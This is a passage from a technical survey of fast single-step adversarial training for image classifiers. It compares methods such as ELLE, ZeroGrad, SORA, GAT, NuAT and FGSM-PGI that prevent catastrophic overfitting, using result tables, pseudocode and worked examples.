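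| Data and budget | ELLE | N-FGSM | N-FGSM + ELLE-A | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 41.8% | 46.5% | 46.7% | 53.0% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 22.2% | 21.2% | 26.4% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 26/255 | 11.7% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 8.9% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 26/255 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 6.1% |

On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM collapsed in some runs above 18/255, and the penalty prevented this. The five-point gain on SVHN at 12/255 is the most useful result. At 26/255 on CIFAR-10, the combined method avoided collapse, but its clean accuracy was only 26.8%, compared with 10% for always guessing one class, so the resulting network has little practical value.

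Researchers also disagree about whether such budgets make sense. On ImageNet at 16/255, Qin and colleagues found an attack that erased a kerb from a photograph of a bobsled and imprinted faint objects on the white background, and they doubt that a network should have to withstand it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues looked at random images attacked at 16/255 on ImageNet and 26/255 on CIFAR, and found that the changes were visible but did not clearly alter what a person would recognise in the picture.

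Longer training separates the methods more clearly. Over 200 epochs, N-FGSM collapsed at 8/255 and above on SVHN and at 18/255 and above on CIFAR-10, where one run failed at about epoch 30. ELLE did not collapse in any of these settings. A WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 gave the following accuracies under PGD-20:

| Budget | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 13.8% | 18.8% |
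| 26/255 | 0.0% | 14.3% |

Even in 1,000-epoch runs at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255, ELLE showed robust overfitting but not catastrophic overfitting, while N-FGSM repeatedly lost and regained its robustness. ELLE-A ended long runs with lower robust accuracy than ELLE because of robust overfitting, so ELLE's constant weight may be the better choice for long runs.

GradAlign collapsed at some budgets, including 8/255, when trained with its default weights and a cosine-shaped learning-rate schedule. It had stayed stable at 8/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's long runs, so the right weight seems to depend on the schedule. Pan and Yao use the same schedules and learning-rate policies for every method in their benchmark to rule out such differences.

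The evidence on ImageNet is weaker. At 8/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy under PGD-50-10 from 13.32% to 14.58%, but this gain was about as large as the standard deviation between runs, and clean accuracy fell by five percentage points. At 2/255, where catastrophic overfitting did not occur, adding ELLE-A lowered both clean and PGD-50-10 accuracy.

### Choosing ELLE's weight

ELLE's regularization weights, λ, are large because the squared errors they multiply are tiny. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend a λ between 4,000 and 20,000, and chose theirs using 1,024 images held out from the training set. On CIFAR-10, ELLE collapsed at some perturbation budgets with λ = 1,000 but not with 5,000. On SVHN, it still collapsed with 10,000, which is within the recommended range, and needed 20,000. Values ten times higher prevented the collapse but reduced robust accuracy at small budgets.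 A λ of 20,000 is the safer starting point for an unfamiliar dataset.

Unlike GradAlign's weight, ELLE's weight λ did not have to grow with the budget ε, possibly because the penalty itself grows with ε. At a given curvature, the interpolation error scales with ε², so the penalty, which is the square of that error, scales with ε⁴. Doubling the budget therefore makes the penalty 16 times as large at the same λ.

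With N-FGSM's noise, a weight of 4,000 was enough on CIFAR-10. ELLE-A also raised its weight less often with the noise, which is consistent with the view that the noise itself keeps the loss nearly linear.

### Where the loss can stay bent

The bound of 2ℓ(x) + 2E requires the error to be small everywhere inside the budget, but a penalty on random points controls only the average error at those points. Random points are also poorly representative of the points that attacks reach.

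ELLE's random points are poorly suited to detecting a bend confined to the FGSM direction. In a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the FGSM step has a Euclidean length of √3072 · ε, about 55ε. Two random points inside the budget typically differ by only 0.8ε along that direction, because positive and negative changes mostly cancel. Interpolation error grows with the square of the distance, so such a bend adds about 4,600 times less error between two random points, on average, than over the full attack step. ELLE can reduce the bend only if the network also bends in other directions, as collapsed networks evidently do.

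The FGSM examples in the main loss cover the direction that the penalty does not. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed these examples and kept only the penalty, PGD-20 accuracy on SVHN at 12/255 fell from 32.17% to 5.07%. This result comes from a single run.

Aiming the penalty at the attack leaves other gaps. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show with a two-pixel function that ELLE-2p's penalty can be exactly zero while the loss has a crease. Their crease happens to be harmless, since FGSM still finds the maximum, but a small change makes it matter. Let both pixels run from 0 to 1, with the image at (½, ½) and a budget of ½, and let

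$$\ell=\begin{cases}2-x_1-x_2&\text{if }x_2\le 2x_1\\[2pt]2-5x_1+x_2&\text{if }x_2>2x_1\end{cases}$$

The two pieces meet along the line x₂ = 2x₁, so the loss is continuous. At the image, the loss is 1 and falls as either pixel rises, so FGSM lowers both pixels to reach (0, 0), where the loss is 2. The maximum loss is 3, at (0, 1).

ELLE-2p compares points on a segment from (0, 0) to a random point. The crease passes through (0, 0), so every segment stays on one side of it, where the loss is exactly linear. The penalty is therefore always zero, even though the attack misses the maximum. Full ELLE would detect the crease if its two random points fell on opposite sides. For example, interpolating between (0, 1) and (1, 1) predicts a loss of 1.5 at the midpoint, where the actual loss is 0.5.

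In practice, ELLE-2p prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 with λ = 1,000 and 5,000, so networks did not converge to this kind of solution there. However, the penalty does not rule it out. Full ELLE has a weaker form of the same problem, because its random pairs will seldom straddle a narrow fold.

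## Zeroing weak gradients and adapting the step length

Some remedies change the attack step instead of adding a linearity penalty to the training loss. ZeroGrad and MultiGrad leave out pixels whose gradient sign is unreliable, while SORA and the method of Kim and colleagues vary the step length.

### Weak gradients have unstable signs

Suppose the gradient at an image with four pixels is (0.9, −0.5, 0.02, −0.01). FGSM uses only the signs, so its perturbation is (ε, −ε, ε, −ε). Under a linear estimate, the loss rises by 1.43ε, and the two pixels with weak gradients contribute 0.03ε of that, or about 2%.

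A small weight update might change the gradient to (0.88, −0.51, −0.01, 0.02). The gradient barely changes, but FGSM now pushes both weak pixels the other way, so each ends up 2ε from its earlier position. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues set the weakest components to zero before taking the sign. With half the entries zeroed, both gradients give the same perturbation, (ε, −ε, 0, 0).

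They believe these flips cause the collapse. At a minimum of the FGSM objective, the direct effect of the weights on the loss must cancel their indirect effect through the perturbation. The indirect effect becomes infinite where a gradient component crosses zero, because the sign jumps there. The direct effect, which training uses to update the weights, would then have to be huge too. This argument is only heuristic. Training ignores the indirect effect, so it is unclear why the weights would approach such a minimum.

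Their measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with the prediction but don't prove it. In the epoch when the network collapsed, the weights of three convolutional layers and the perturbations of a fixed batch both changed far more than before, but the measurements don't show which came first. Zeroing the weakest 35% of gradient components removed the jump in the perturbations, but one would expect the same of any remedy that prevents the collapse.

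*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2026) instead attributes catastrophic overfitting to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian, the matrix that describes how the input gradient changes with the weights. This matrix also appears in ZeroGrad's derivation. The two explanations are compatible because, as the matrix grows, a weight update of the same size flips more of the input gradient's signs.

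### ZeroGrad

```
ZeroGrad training
1  start:      δ = uniform random noise between −ε and ε
2  gradient:   g = gradient of loss(x + δ, y) with respect to δ
3  threshold:  t = q-quantile of |g|, separate for each image
4  zero:       set g to 0 wherever |g| < t
5  attack:     δ = clip(δ + 2ε · sign(g), −ε, ε)
6  update:     move the weights against the gradient of loss(x + δ, y)
```

Line 4 of the published pseudocode omits the absolute value of the gradient, so code that follows it literally would also zero every negative component.

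A step of 2ε moves each pixel with a strong gradient to the ε limit, whatever its starting noise, while pixels with weak gradients keep their noise. With q = 0, the method would be FGSM-RS with a step of 2ε, which collapses at ε = 8/255. The average change per pixel is (1 − q/2)ε, or 6.6/255 for q = 0.35, close to the 6.5/255 that Golgooni and colleagues measured.

Shorter perturbations also make training more stable, but perturbation size alone does not explain ZeroGrad's advantage. With its usual step, FGSM-RS had an average perturbation of 6.8/255 and a robust accuracy of 45.10%. With a step of ε, these were 6.0/255 and 45.44%. ZeroGrad's average perturbation lies between these two sizes, but its robust accuracy was 47.55%.

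The best share of gradient components to zero, q, depends on the dataset. Golgooni and colleagues used q = 0.35 on CIFAR-10, 0.45 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on SVHN. To choose q, they suggest estimating the share of pixels irrelevant to the label, which is large for house-number photographs with a lot of background. On CIFAR-10, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered robust accuracy from 48.00% to 45.98%, so the best value is the smallest one that prevents catastrophic overfitting.

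A one-pixel calculation shows why no single quantile suits every dataset. Let the loss have slope |g| and bend downward with curvature c. A step of ε changes the loss by

$$\varepsilon|g|-\tfrac12c\,\varepsilon^2$$

which is negative when |g| < cε/2. The step then makes the image easier to classify. The threshold depends on the curvature and the budget, neither of which the quantile measures. *SORA* gives a version for many pixels that pairs each pixel with one eigenvalue of H, which is strictly correct only if the pixels do not interact.

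If the right q is unknown, it can be adjusted during training. Golgooni and colleagues started with q = 0.25 and saved checkpoints. When the network collapsed, they restored the checkpoint from the previous epoch and continued with q = 0.45. This kept a CIFAR-10 run going for 100 epochs, but its best robust accuracy was 42.27%, about five points below the 30-epoch run with q = 0.35. At a budget of 16/255, the same procedure reached only 19.34%, while de Jorge and colleagues measured 27.7% for N-FGSM.

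### MultiGrad

A weak gradient can still have a stable sign, so MultiGrad checks whether the signs agree. It computes the gradient at N random starting points and perturbs a pixel only if all N signs match. The step has length ε and starts from the clean image. If a pixel's sign is random, all the signs match with probability 1/2 for N = 2 and 1/4 for N = 3.

The share of pixels left out adjusts automatically during training. Each pixel changes by either ε or nothing, so the average change divided by ε is the share of pixels kept. The average change fell from 7.15/255 in the second epoch to 6.13/255 in the 52nd, so the share kept fell from about 89% to 77%.

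The next table gives results at 8/255, with clean accuracy first and then robust accuracy under PGD-50-10. Training times are for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 with one T4 graphics card:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.3 / 45.1 | 56.9 / 23.8 | 92.3 / 38.7 | 22.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 81.6 / 47.6 | 53.7 / 25.1 | 88.4 / 39.4 | 22.6 |
| MultiGrad, N = 3 | 81.4 / 47.9 | 53.3 / 25.3 | 90.3 / 43.7 | 43.9 |
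| GradAlign | 81.0 / 47.6 | 51.9 / 24.5 | 92.4 / 42.1 | 87.9 |
| PGD-2 | 82.2 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 26.7 | 92.7 / 47.3 | 33.8 |
| PGD-10 | 81.9 / 50.0 | 51.3 / 26.8 | 91.9 / 52.1 | 124.2 |

FGSM-RS used a step of ε on CIFAR-100 and 0.875ε on SVHN. With its standard step of 1.25ε, it ended at 0.00% on CIFAR-100.

ZeroGrad matches GradAlign's robustness on CIFAR-10 in about a quarter of the time. The 2023 journal version of *ZeroGrad* describes the overhead as almost nothing, and the measured times support this. MultiGrad is harder to justify because PGD-2 trains faster on a single card and is more robust on all three datasets. MultiGrad can compute its gradients in parallel on several cards, whereas PGD must take its steps in order, but this saves time only if spare cards are available. Using two starts instead of three would also reduce the computation. On CIFAR-10, N = 2 gave 48.18%, and larger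 values up to 5 were not consistently better.

The SVHN results for ZeroGrad and MultiGrad come from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, because ZeroGrad's accuracy declined later in training. The GradAlign and PGD figures match Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results, which were measured without early stopping, so the comparison favours ZeroGrad and MultiGrad. ZeroGrad also looks less robust than MultiGrad on SVHN under AutoAttack, scoring 30.07% compared with 38.20%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where they scored 43.48% and 44.39%.

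### Training on the first mistake

Zeroing the gradients of weak pixels does not help when the loss curves along a strong one. In the earlier two-pixel example, the slopes at the original image are 0.4 and 0.01. Zeroing the weaker slope gives the perturbation (8, 0), where the loss is 0.20, the same as at the original image, because the step along the first pixel is too long.

The method of Kim and colleagues looks for a shorter step that already fools the network:

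```
Training with intermediate steps (c checkpoints)
1  start:   η = uniform random noise between −ε and ε
2  attack:  g = gradient of loss(x + η, y) with respect to η
3           δ = η + 1.25ε · sign(g)
4  check:   classify x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c, ..., x + δ
5  choose:  if x + η was misclassified in line 2:  x' = x
            otherwise:  x' = first misclassified image in line 4,
                        or x + δ if there is none
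6  update:  move the weights against the gradient of loss(x', y)
```

The published pseudocode omits the sign function in line 3, although the accompanying text uses it. It also doesn't show the perturbation being clipped back to the budget, whereas FGSM-RS clips it after the same start and step.

With four checkpoints, the first perturbation in the two-pixel example would be (2, 2), ignoring the random start. The loss there is 0.82, above the misclassification threshold of 0.69, so the method trains on that image. Half the FGSM step gives a higher loss of 1.04. The method finds mistakes that FGSM misses, but it doesn't necessarily use the strongest attack along the line.

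The checkpoints need only forward passes, which take little memory because the software does not have to store intermediate results for a backward pass. One batch takes c + 4 passes, compared with four for FGSM and six for PGD-2. In practice, the method was slightly faster than PGD-2 even with four checkpoints. Kim and colleagues trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at 8/255, with three seeds:

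| Method | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| Intermediate steps, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The method prevented the collapse and had the highest clean accuracy, but it was less robust than PGD-2, which took only 15% longer. Adding a fourth checkpoint brought no improvement. All the robust accuracies are low because the runs were long and did not use early stopping. The networks reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD-7 on the training images, but little of that robustness carried over to new images.

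In early epochs the network misclassifies most images before any attack, so the method trains mainly on clean images. The average perturbation then grows as the network improves. To test whether this gradual increase was enough by itself, Kim and colleagues trained FGSM-RS with the same average perturbation size in each epoch, using that size for every image. Catastrophic overfitting still occurred, so choosing the length separately for each image matters.

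Results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, follow the same pattern. The method with three checkpoints reached 49.6% clean and 7.8% robust accuracy in 25.7 hours, while PGD-2 reached 46.3% and 10.3% in 27.7 hours.

The preprint by Kim and colleagues also contains a result that counts against their explanation of the collapse. GradAlign, with its default CIFAR-10 weight of 0.2, collapsed on Tiny ImageNet at epoch 67. By epoch 89 the band of misclassified points along the FGSM direction had disappeared, but accuracy under PGD-7 was still almost zero. The remaining adversarial examples must have been in other directions, which testing points along a single line cannot detect.

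### Overfitting to one step length

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and high at 6/255. When they instead moved the pixels against the sign of the gradient, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training with a large step of fixed length.

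They present the phenomenon as previously overlooked, but Kim and colleagues had already described the misclassified band and explained it the same way. The remedy, SORA (Second-Order Adaptive), is newer. It estimates a suitable step length from the curvature of the loss, without extra forward passes.

Write p for the sign of the gradient g. To second order, the loss after a step of length α is

$$\ell(x+\alpha p)\approx\ell(x)+\alpha\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\alpha^2\,p^\top Hp$$

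If the loss bends downward along p, this expression has its maximum at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). Computing H would be expensive, but the gradient g′ at the end of the step reveals the curvature, since g′ ≈ g + αHp. Substituting gives

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-v},\qquad v=\frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

The linearity coefficient v compares the slope along p after the step with the slope before it. If the loss is a straight line, v = 1 and the best step has no limit. If v = 0, the step ended at the peak. If v is negative, the step went past the peak.

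In the two-pixel example, the slope along the FGSM direction falls from 0.41 at the image to −0.39 after the full step of 8, so v ≈ −0.95. The formula gives α* = 8/1.95 = 4.1, which is the actual peak along that direction.

SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, for stability, and caps the result at 2ε. At a budget of 8/255, the step length is 5.1/255 when v = 0 and 10.2/255 when v = 0.5, and the cap of 16/255 applies from about v = 0.68. The formula gives the location of the peak only if its numerator equals the length of the step just taken, although Teymourian and colleagues argue that a small constant does not affect the derivation. In the example, the constant gives 2.6/255 instead of 4.1/255. SORA's formula is therefore better understood as a rule that shortens the step when the slope drops than as a calculation of the best length.

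```
SORA training (v starts at 0.99)
1  limit:     α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v)), or 2ε if v ≥ 1
2  start:     η = uniform random noise between −ε and ε
3  gradient:  g = gradient of loss(x + η, y) with respect to x
4  lengths:   a = uniform random number between 0 and α*,
              separate for each pixel value
5  attack:    x' = x + η + a · sign(g), then clip x' to the range 0 to 1
6  update:    move the weights against the gradient of loss(x', y),
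              and keep g' = gradient of that loss with respect to x'
7  linearity: v = 0.95 · v + 0.05 · (sign(g) · g') / (sum of |g|)
```

The backward pass in line 6 already runs through almost the whole network, so extending it to the input adds very little computation. But g′ is available only after the attack, too late to set the length for the same batch. SORA therefore uses it for the next batch, assuming that the weights have barely changed and that different batches have similar curvature. The running average in line 7 smooths differences between batches. An old value loses half its influence in about 14 batches, which is fast compared with the 75 batches that the collapse took in Pan's run. The cosine between g and g′, called PertAlign, also serves as a warning signal.

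SORA uses one limit for all images, which seems to conflict with the experiment in which the same average perturbation for every image did not prevent the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues justify the single limit by noting that the collapse affects all images at once. SORA also differs from that experiment in that its limit responds to curvature and the actual step lengths vary from pixel to pixel.

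### How much the adaptive length contributes

On CIFAR-10, SORA's step length stayed at its cap throughout training, except in a few early batches. At the cap, each pixel's step varies uniformly between 0 and 2ε, which is the same as a fixed step of ε plus a second random noise term between −ε and ε. Because the perturbation isn't clipped back to the budget, this is very close to N-FGSM. The two methods performed almost identically at the usual batch size of 128, with 79.9% clean and 48.6% PGD-10 accuracy for SORA and 79.1% and 48.7% for N-FGSM.

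The step length did change throughout training on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Teymourian and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time on this dataset:

| Version | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SORA | 84.69% | 57.51% | 45.56% |
| No random lengths per pixel | 85.67% | 58.89% | 45.35% |
| Clamped step size | 86.82% | 52.02% | 34.08% |
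| No adaptive length | 89.93% | 28.30% | 17.23% |

Adapting the step length raises PGD-10 accuracy by 28 points. Varying the length at random between pixels adds only 0.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that variability in the step is crucial. The random start was still present in that version, however, and may have provided enough variety. PGD-10 also overstates robustness on this dataset, where SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.54%.

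The numerator and the averaging rate were also tuned on PathMNIST, because neither made a difference on CIFAR, so the ablation shows SORA under favourable conditions. With the cap at 2ε and the averaging rate at 0.05, PGD-10 accuracy was 44.01% for a numerator of 0.01 and 45.56% for 0.02, but only 19.90% for 0.05. With a numerator of 0.05, the cap already applies from v = 0.20, so the step rarely becomes shorter. With the numerator at 0.02, reducing the averaging rate from 0.05 to 0.02 lowered accuracy to 35.84%.

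Lowering the cap to 1.5ε made these choices much less risky. All nine combinations of numerator and averaging rate then scored between 40% and 47% on PathMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 45.7% and raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 84.0%. Someone training on an unfamiliar dataset could start with the published settings and reduce the cap if the run becomes unstable.

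### Other ways to adapt the step

*SORA* describes several other methods that vary the step. ATAS (Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step-Sizes) keeps a running average of each image's squared gradient length. Writing s for the square root of that average, its default step is

$$\alpha=2\varepsilon\cdot\frac{0.01}{0.01+s}$$

An image with almost no gradient gets a step of 2ε, and one with s = 0.01 gets a step of ε. Larger gradients lead to shorter steps, a sensible precaution because input gradients grow sharply during the collapse. However, a gradient can also be large where the loss is steep but linear, and a full step would work well there. Another method chooses step lengths by reinforcement learning, and a third sets each image's step length by how similar its starting noise is to the gradient direction.

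Mehouachi and Jabari, in *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, adapt the norm that limits the attack. They observed that, at small budgets, the collapse occurs mainly under the ℓ∞ norm and much less under the Euclidean norm, ℓ2. An ℓ2 step moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so in the four-pixel example the third pixel would move about 2% as far as the first. Their method chooses the norm according to how strongly the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. Norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ gradually reduce the movement of pixels with weak gradients, whereas ZeroGrad sets gradients below a threshold to zero.

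## Penalising the network's outputs and reusing earlier perturbations

Unlike methods that adapt the attack step, another group changes the training loss by penalising the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for an attacked copy. This is simpler than GradAlign or CURE and needs no double backpropagation. The penalty also covers a case that GradAlign ignores, where the loss is steep but linear.

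### GAT

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, proposed Guided Adversarial Training (GAT). Write f(x) for the probabilities that the network gives to the classes. GAT trains on the clean image with its label and adds the squared distance between the clean and the attacked probabilities:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|_2^2$$

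If the network outputs probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the attacked copy, the squared distance between them is 0.08, out of a maximum of 2. TRADES, an established multi-step method, also applies the label to the clean image and penalises the attacked output for differing from the clean one, but it needs ten attack steps.

GAT uses the same distance to strengthen the attack:

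```
GAT training
1  start:   δ = +ε/2 or −ε/2 at random, separate for each pixel
2  attack:  D = squared distance between f(x + δ) and f(x)
3           g = gradient of loss(x + δ, y) + λ · D with respect to δ
            (every other batch leaves out λ · D)
4           δ = clip(δ + ε · sign(g), −ε, ε)
5           clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1
6  update:  move the weights against the gradient of loss(x, y)
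            + λ · squared distance between f(x + δ) and f(x)
```

The gradient of D is the sum of the gradients of all the class probabilities, each weighted by how far the starting noise has moved that probability. The attack is therefore biased towards whichever class the noise made more likely. Without noise, D and its gradient would both be zero.

The start also affects the length of the perturbation. A pixel with a positive gradient that starts at −ε/2 ends at ε/2, while one that starts at ε/2 overshoots and is clipped to ε. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, half the pixels therefore change by ε/2 and half by ε. The root-mean-square change is 0.79ε, or 6.3/255 at the usual budget of 8/255, which is smaller than in FGSM-RS.

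These half-length changes matter because the penalty measures the output only at the attacked image. In the earlier two-pixel example, the correct class has probability 0.82 at the original image, 0.35 halfway along the FGSM step and 0.76 at the end. The squared distance from the clean output is 0.43 halfway along but 0.008 at the end, so a penalty on the full step would be very small despite the bend. In this example, GAT's start places the first pixel exactly at the peak in half the draws.

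Sriramanan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 10, and multiplied λ by 4 at the second learning-rate cut because they found that the loss surface becomes more convoluted as training goes on. After 100 epochs, GAT reached 80.49% clean accuracy and 47.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.83% and 43.12% for FGSM-RS. With the larger WideResNet-34-10, GAT's AutoAttack accuracy rose to 50.27%, while that of FGSM-RS barely changed, at 43.14%.

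Evaluating GAT with PGD attacks overestimates its robustness. Its ResNet-18 scored 5.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under a 500-step PGD attack, twice the drop for FGSM-RS. The 2020 paper also reports only 44.57% for PGD training, well below GAT's result. A year later, the same group reported 48.75% for PGD training on the same network, which is higher than GAT's result.

### NuAT

GAT limits changes in every output equally, and its designers came to think this too strict. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, replaced the squared distance with a penalty on the whole batch, and called the method Nuclear-Norm Adversarial Training (NuAT). It works on the logits, the network's raw outputs before their conversion into probabilities. Let X be a batch of M images, Δ their perturbations, and Z(X) the matrix with one row of logits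 for each image. The loss is

$$\ell(X,Y)+\lambda\,\big\|Z(X+\Delta)-Z(X)\big\|_*,\qquad \|A\|_*=\sum_i\sigma_i(A)$$

The numbers σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix, and their sum is its nuclear norm. Any such matrix is a sum of separate patterns. In each pattern, all images move along one direction in the space of classes, each by its own amount, and the singular value is the size of the pattern. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

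This example has two images in the batch and four classes: cat, dog, lorry and ship. Each row below gives the change that the attack makes to the logits.

| Case | Image 1 | Image 2 | Sum of squares | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move from cat to dog | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| One moves from cat to dog, one from lorry to ship | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 1) | 4 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 2.83 |

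A squared penalty on the logits would be the same in both cases. The nuclear norm is 41% larger in the second, so it penalises scattered changes more heavily than a change that many images share.

Halving every entry also halves the nuclear norm but quarters a squared penalty, so the nuclear norm's pull towards zero does not weaken as a pattern gets smaller. It can therefore remove minor patterns, much as a penalty on absolute values sets small coefficients to zero.

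The attack maximises the same norm, which instead spreads the attacked images over many wrong classes. Sriramanan and colleagues checked this on an ordinary ResNet-18 by measuring the entropy of the predictions for each class of attacked images, which is higher when the predictions are spread more evenly. It was 0.97 for the nuclear-norm attack and 0.87 for one that maximised the square root of the sum of squares.

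Otherwise NuAT follows the GAT listing, including the sign-valued noise and the batches that leave the extra term out of the attack. The term's weight rises linearly from zero to a maximum of 4.5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training failed catastrophically when the maximum was 7 or more. The network also collapsed when Sriramanan and colleagues held the weight at 5 in the training loss but set it very low in the attack, so the term in the attack contributes to stability.

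Their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with clean accuracy first and then AutoAttack accuracy, were:

| Method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 82.8 / 43.1 | 82.1 / 43.1 |
| GAT | 80.5 / 47.3 | 85.2 / 50.1 |
| NuAT | 81.0 / 49.2 | 85.3 / 50.8 |
| PGD-10 | 81.1 / 48.8 | 86.1 / 52.2 |
| TRADES | 81.5 / 49.1 | 85.5 / 53.8 |

On the ResNet-18, NuAT's gain over GAT is clear only under attacks stronger than plain PGD. Under 500-step PGD, NuAT scores 53.0% and GAT 53.1%. Under GAMA-PGD, a 100-step attack whose loss includes GAT's squared distance, NuAT scores 49.5% and GAT 47.8%. NuAT also outperforms GAT on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 31.96% under AutoAttack compared with 28.92% for GAT and 32.98% for PGD training.

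Sriramanan and colleagues describe the single-step method as less stable in large networks and long runs, and they trained the WideResNet for 55 epochs, compared with 200 for PGD. They also built a hybrid version that compares the loss on each clean batch with the previous epoch's average. It uses a two-step attack on that batch if the ratio falls below a threshold, which rises from 0.7 to 1.0 late in training. The extra steps took as much computation as five more epochs and raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 51.58%.

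Like GAT, NuAT becomes unstable at large budgets. In *Make Some Noise*, NuAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.8% at a budget of 2/255 to 71.1% at 10/255, then rose to 80.1% at 16/255, a sign of collapse. With N-FGSM's noise and the same penalty, training did not collapse and clean accuracy kept falling to 52.8%.

### AAER

An attack is meant to raise the loss, but in a network whose loss surface has become distorted, it lowers the loss on some training images. Lin, Yu and Liu call the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples and observed that their number is closely tied to catastrophic overfitting. Their method, AAER (*Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, 2024), adds a penalty based on how many of these examples a batch contains and how much the network's outputs vary on them. After catastrophic overfitting occurs, this variation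 differs sharply between abnormal and normal examples.

The number of abnormal examples can't serve as a penalty on its own because it changes only in whole steps and has no useful gradient, so the output term has to provide the gradient for updating the weights. Finding the abnormal examples only requires comparing clean and attacked losses.

The definition misses some cases of the failure it is meant to detect. In the two-pixel example, the full FGSM step skips a stretch of misclassified images but still raises the loss slightly, from 0.20 to 0.28, so the example counts as normal. AAER takes effect only when the overshoot is large enough for the loss to end below its starting value.

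Its results are uneven. Pan lists AutoAttack scores, taken from the benchmark by Pan and Yao, for the version that uses N-FGSM's noise. Adding the penalty lowered N-FGSM's score slightly on CIFAR-10, from 47.8% to 47.4%, and on CIFAR-100, from 24.9% to 22.7%. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, the score fell from 18.8% to 8.7% and was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points between seeds.

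### FGSM-PGI

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, focused on the attack's starting point. They found that the training attack's success rate dropped sharply when plain FGSM and FGSM-RS collapsed, but held up in two-step PGD (PGD-2) training. PGD-2 is FGSM with a start that is itself adversarial, but computing that start takes an extra gradient. A perturbation saved from earlier in training can provide the start without that computation.

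Their method, FGSM-PGI (prior-guided initialization), comes in three versions that differ in what they store:

- **FGSM-BP** starts from the perturbations of the previous batch, which belong to other images. It stores one batch.
- **FGSM-EP** starts from each image's own perturbation in the previous epoch. It stores one perturbation for every training image.
- **FGSM-MEP** also keeps a running sum of each image's past gradient signs, and uses it to choose the next start. It stores two arrays for every image.

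At four bytes a value, one array of stored perturbations takes about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10 and more than 700 GB for ImageNet, where Jia and colleagues used only FGSM-BP. The two per-image versions have to apply each image's random crop and flip to its stored perturbation too, or the perturbation will no longer line up with the image.

```
FGSM-MEP training (η and m come from the image's last visit)
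1  gradient:  s = sign(gradient of loss(x + η, y) with respect to x)
2  attack:    δ = clip(η + α · s, −ε, ε)
3  memory:    m = 0.3 · m + s
4  store:     next η = clip(η + α · sign(m), −ε, ε)
5  update:    move the weights against the gradient of loss(x + δ, y)
              + 10 · squared distance between f(x + δ) and f(x + η)
```

FGSM-EP omits line 3 and stores δ as the next η. As published, FGSM-MEP does the same unless a gradient is exactly zero. The old signs in m contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43, while the current sign contributes 1, so sign(m) equals s and line 4 stores δ. The measured results still differ, so either the experiments accumulated something other than signs or the gap is due to chance. The released code is worth checking before implementing FGSM-MEP.

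The penalty in line 5 compares two perturbed images, the start of the attack and its end, where GAT compares the attacked image with the clean one. Jia and colleagues tested starts and penalty separately, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs. Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint and then at the last:

| Start | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (FGSM-RS) | 37.1 / 0.0 | 46.8 / 46.8 |
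| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 43.3 / 42.1 | 47.5 / 47.2 |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 43.4 / 42.8 | 47.9 / 46.8 |
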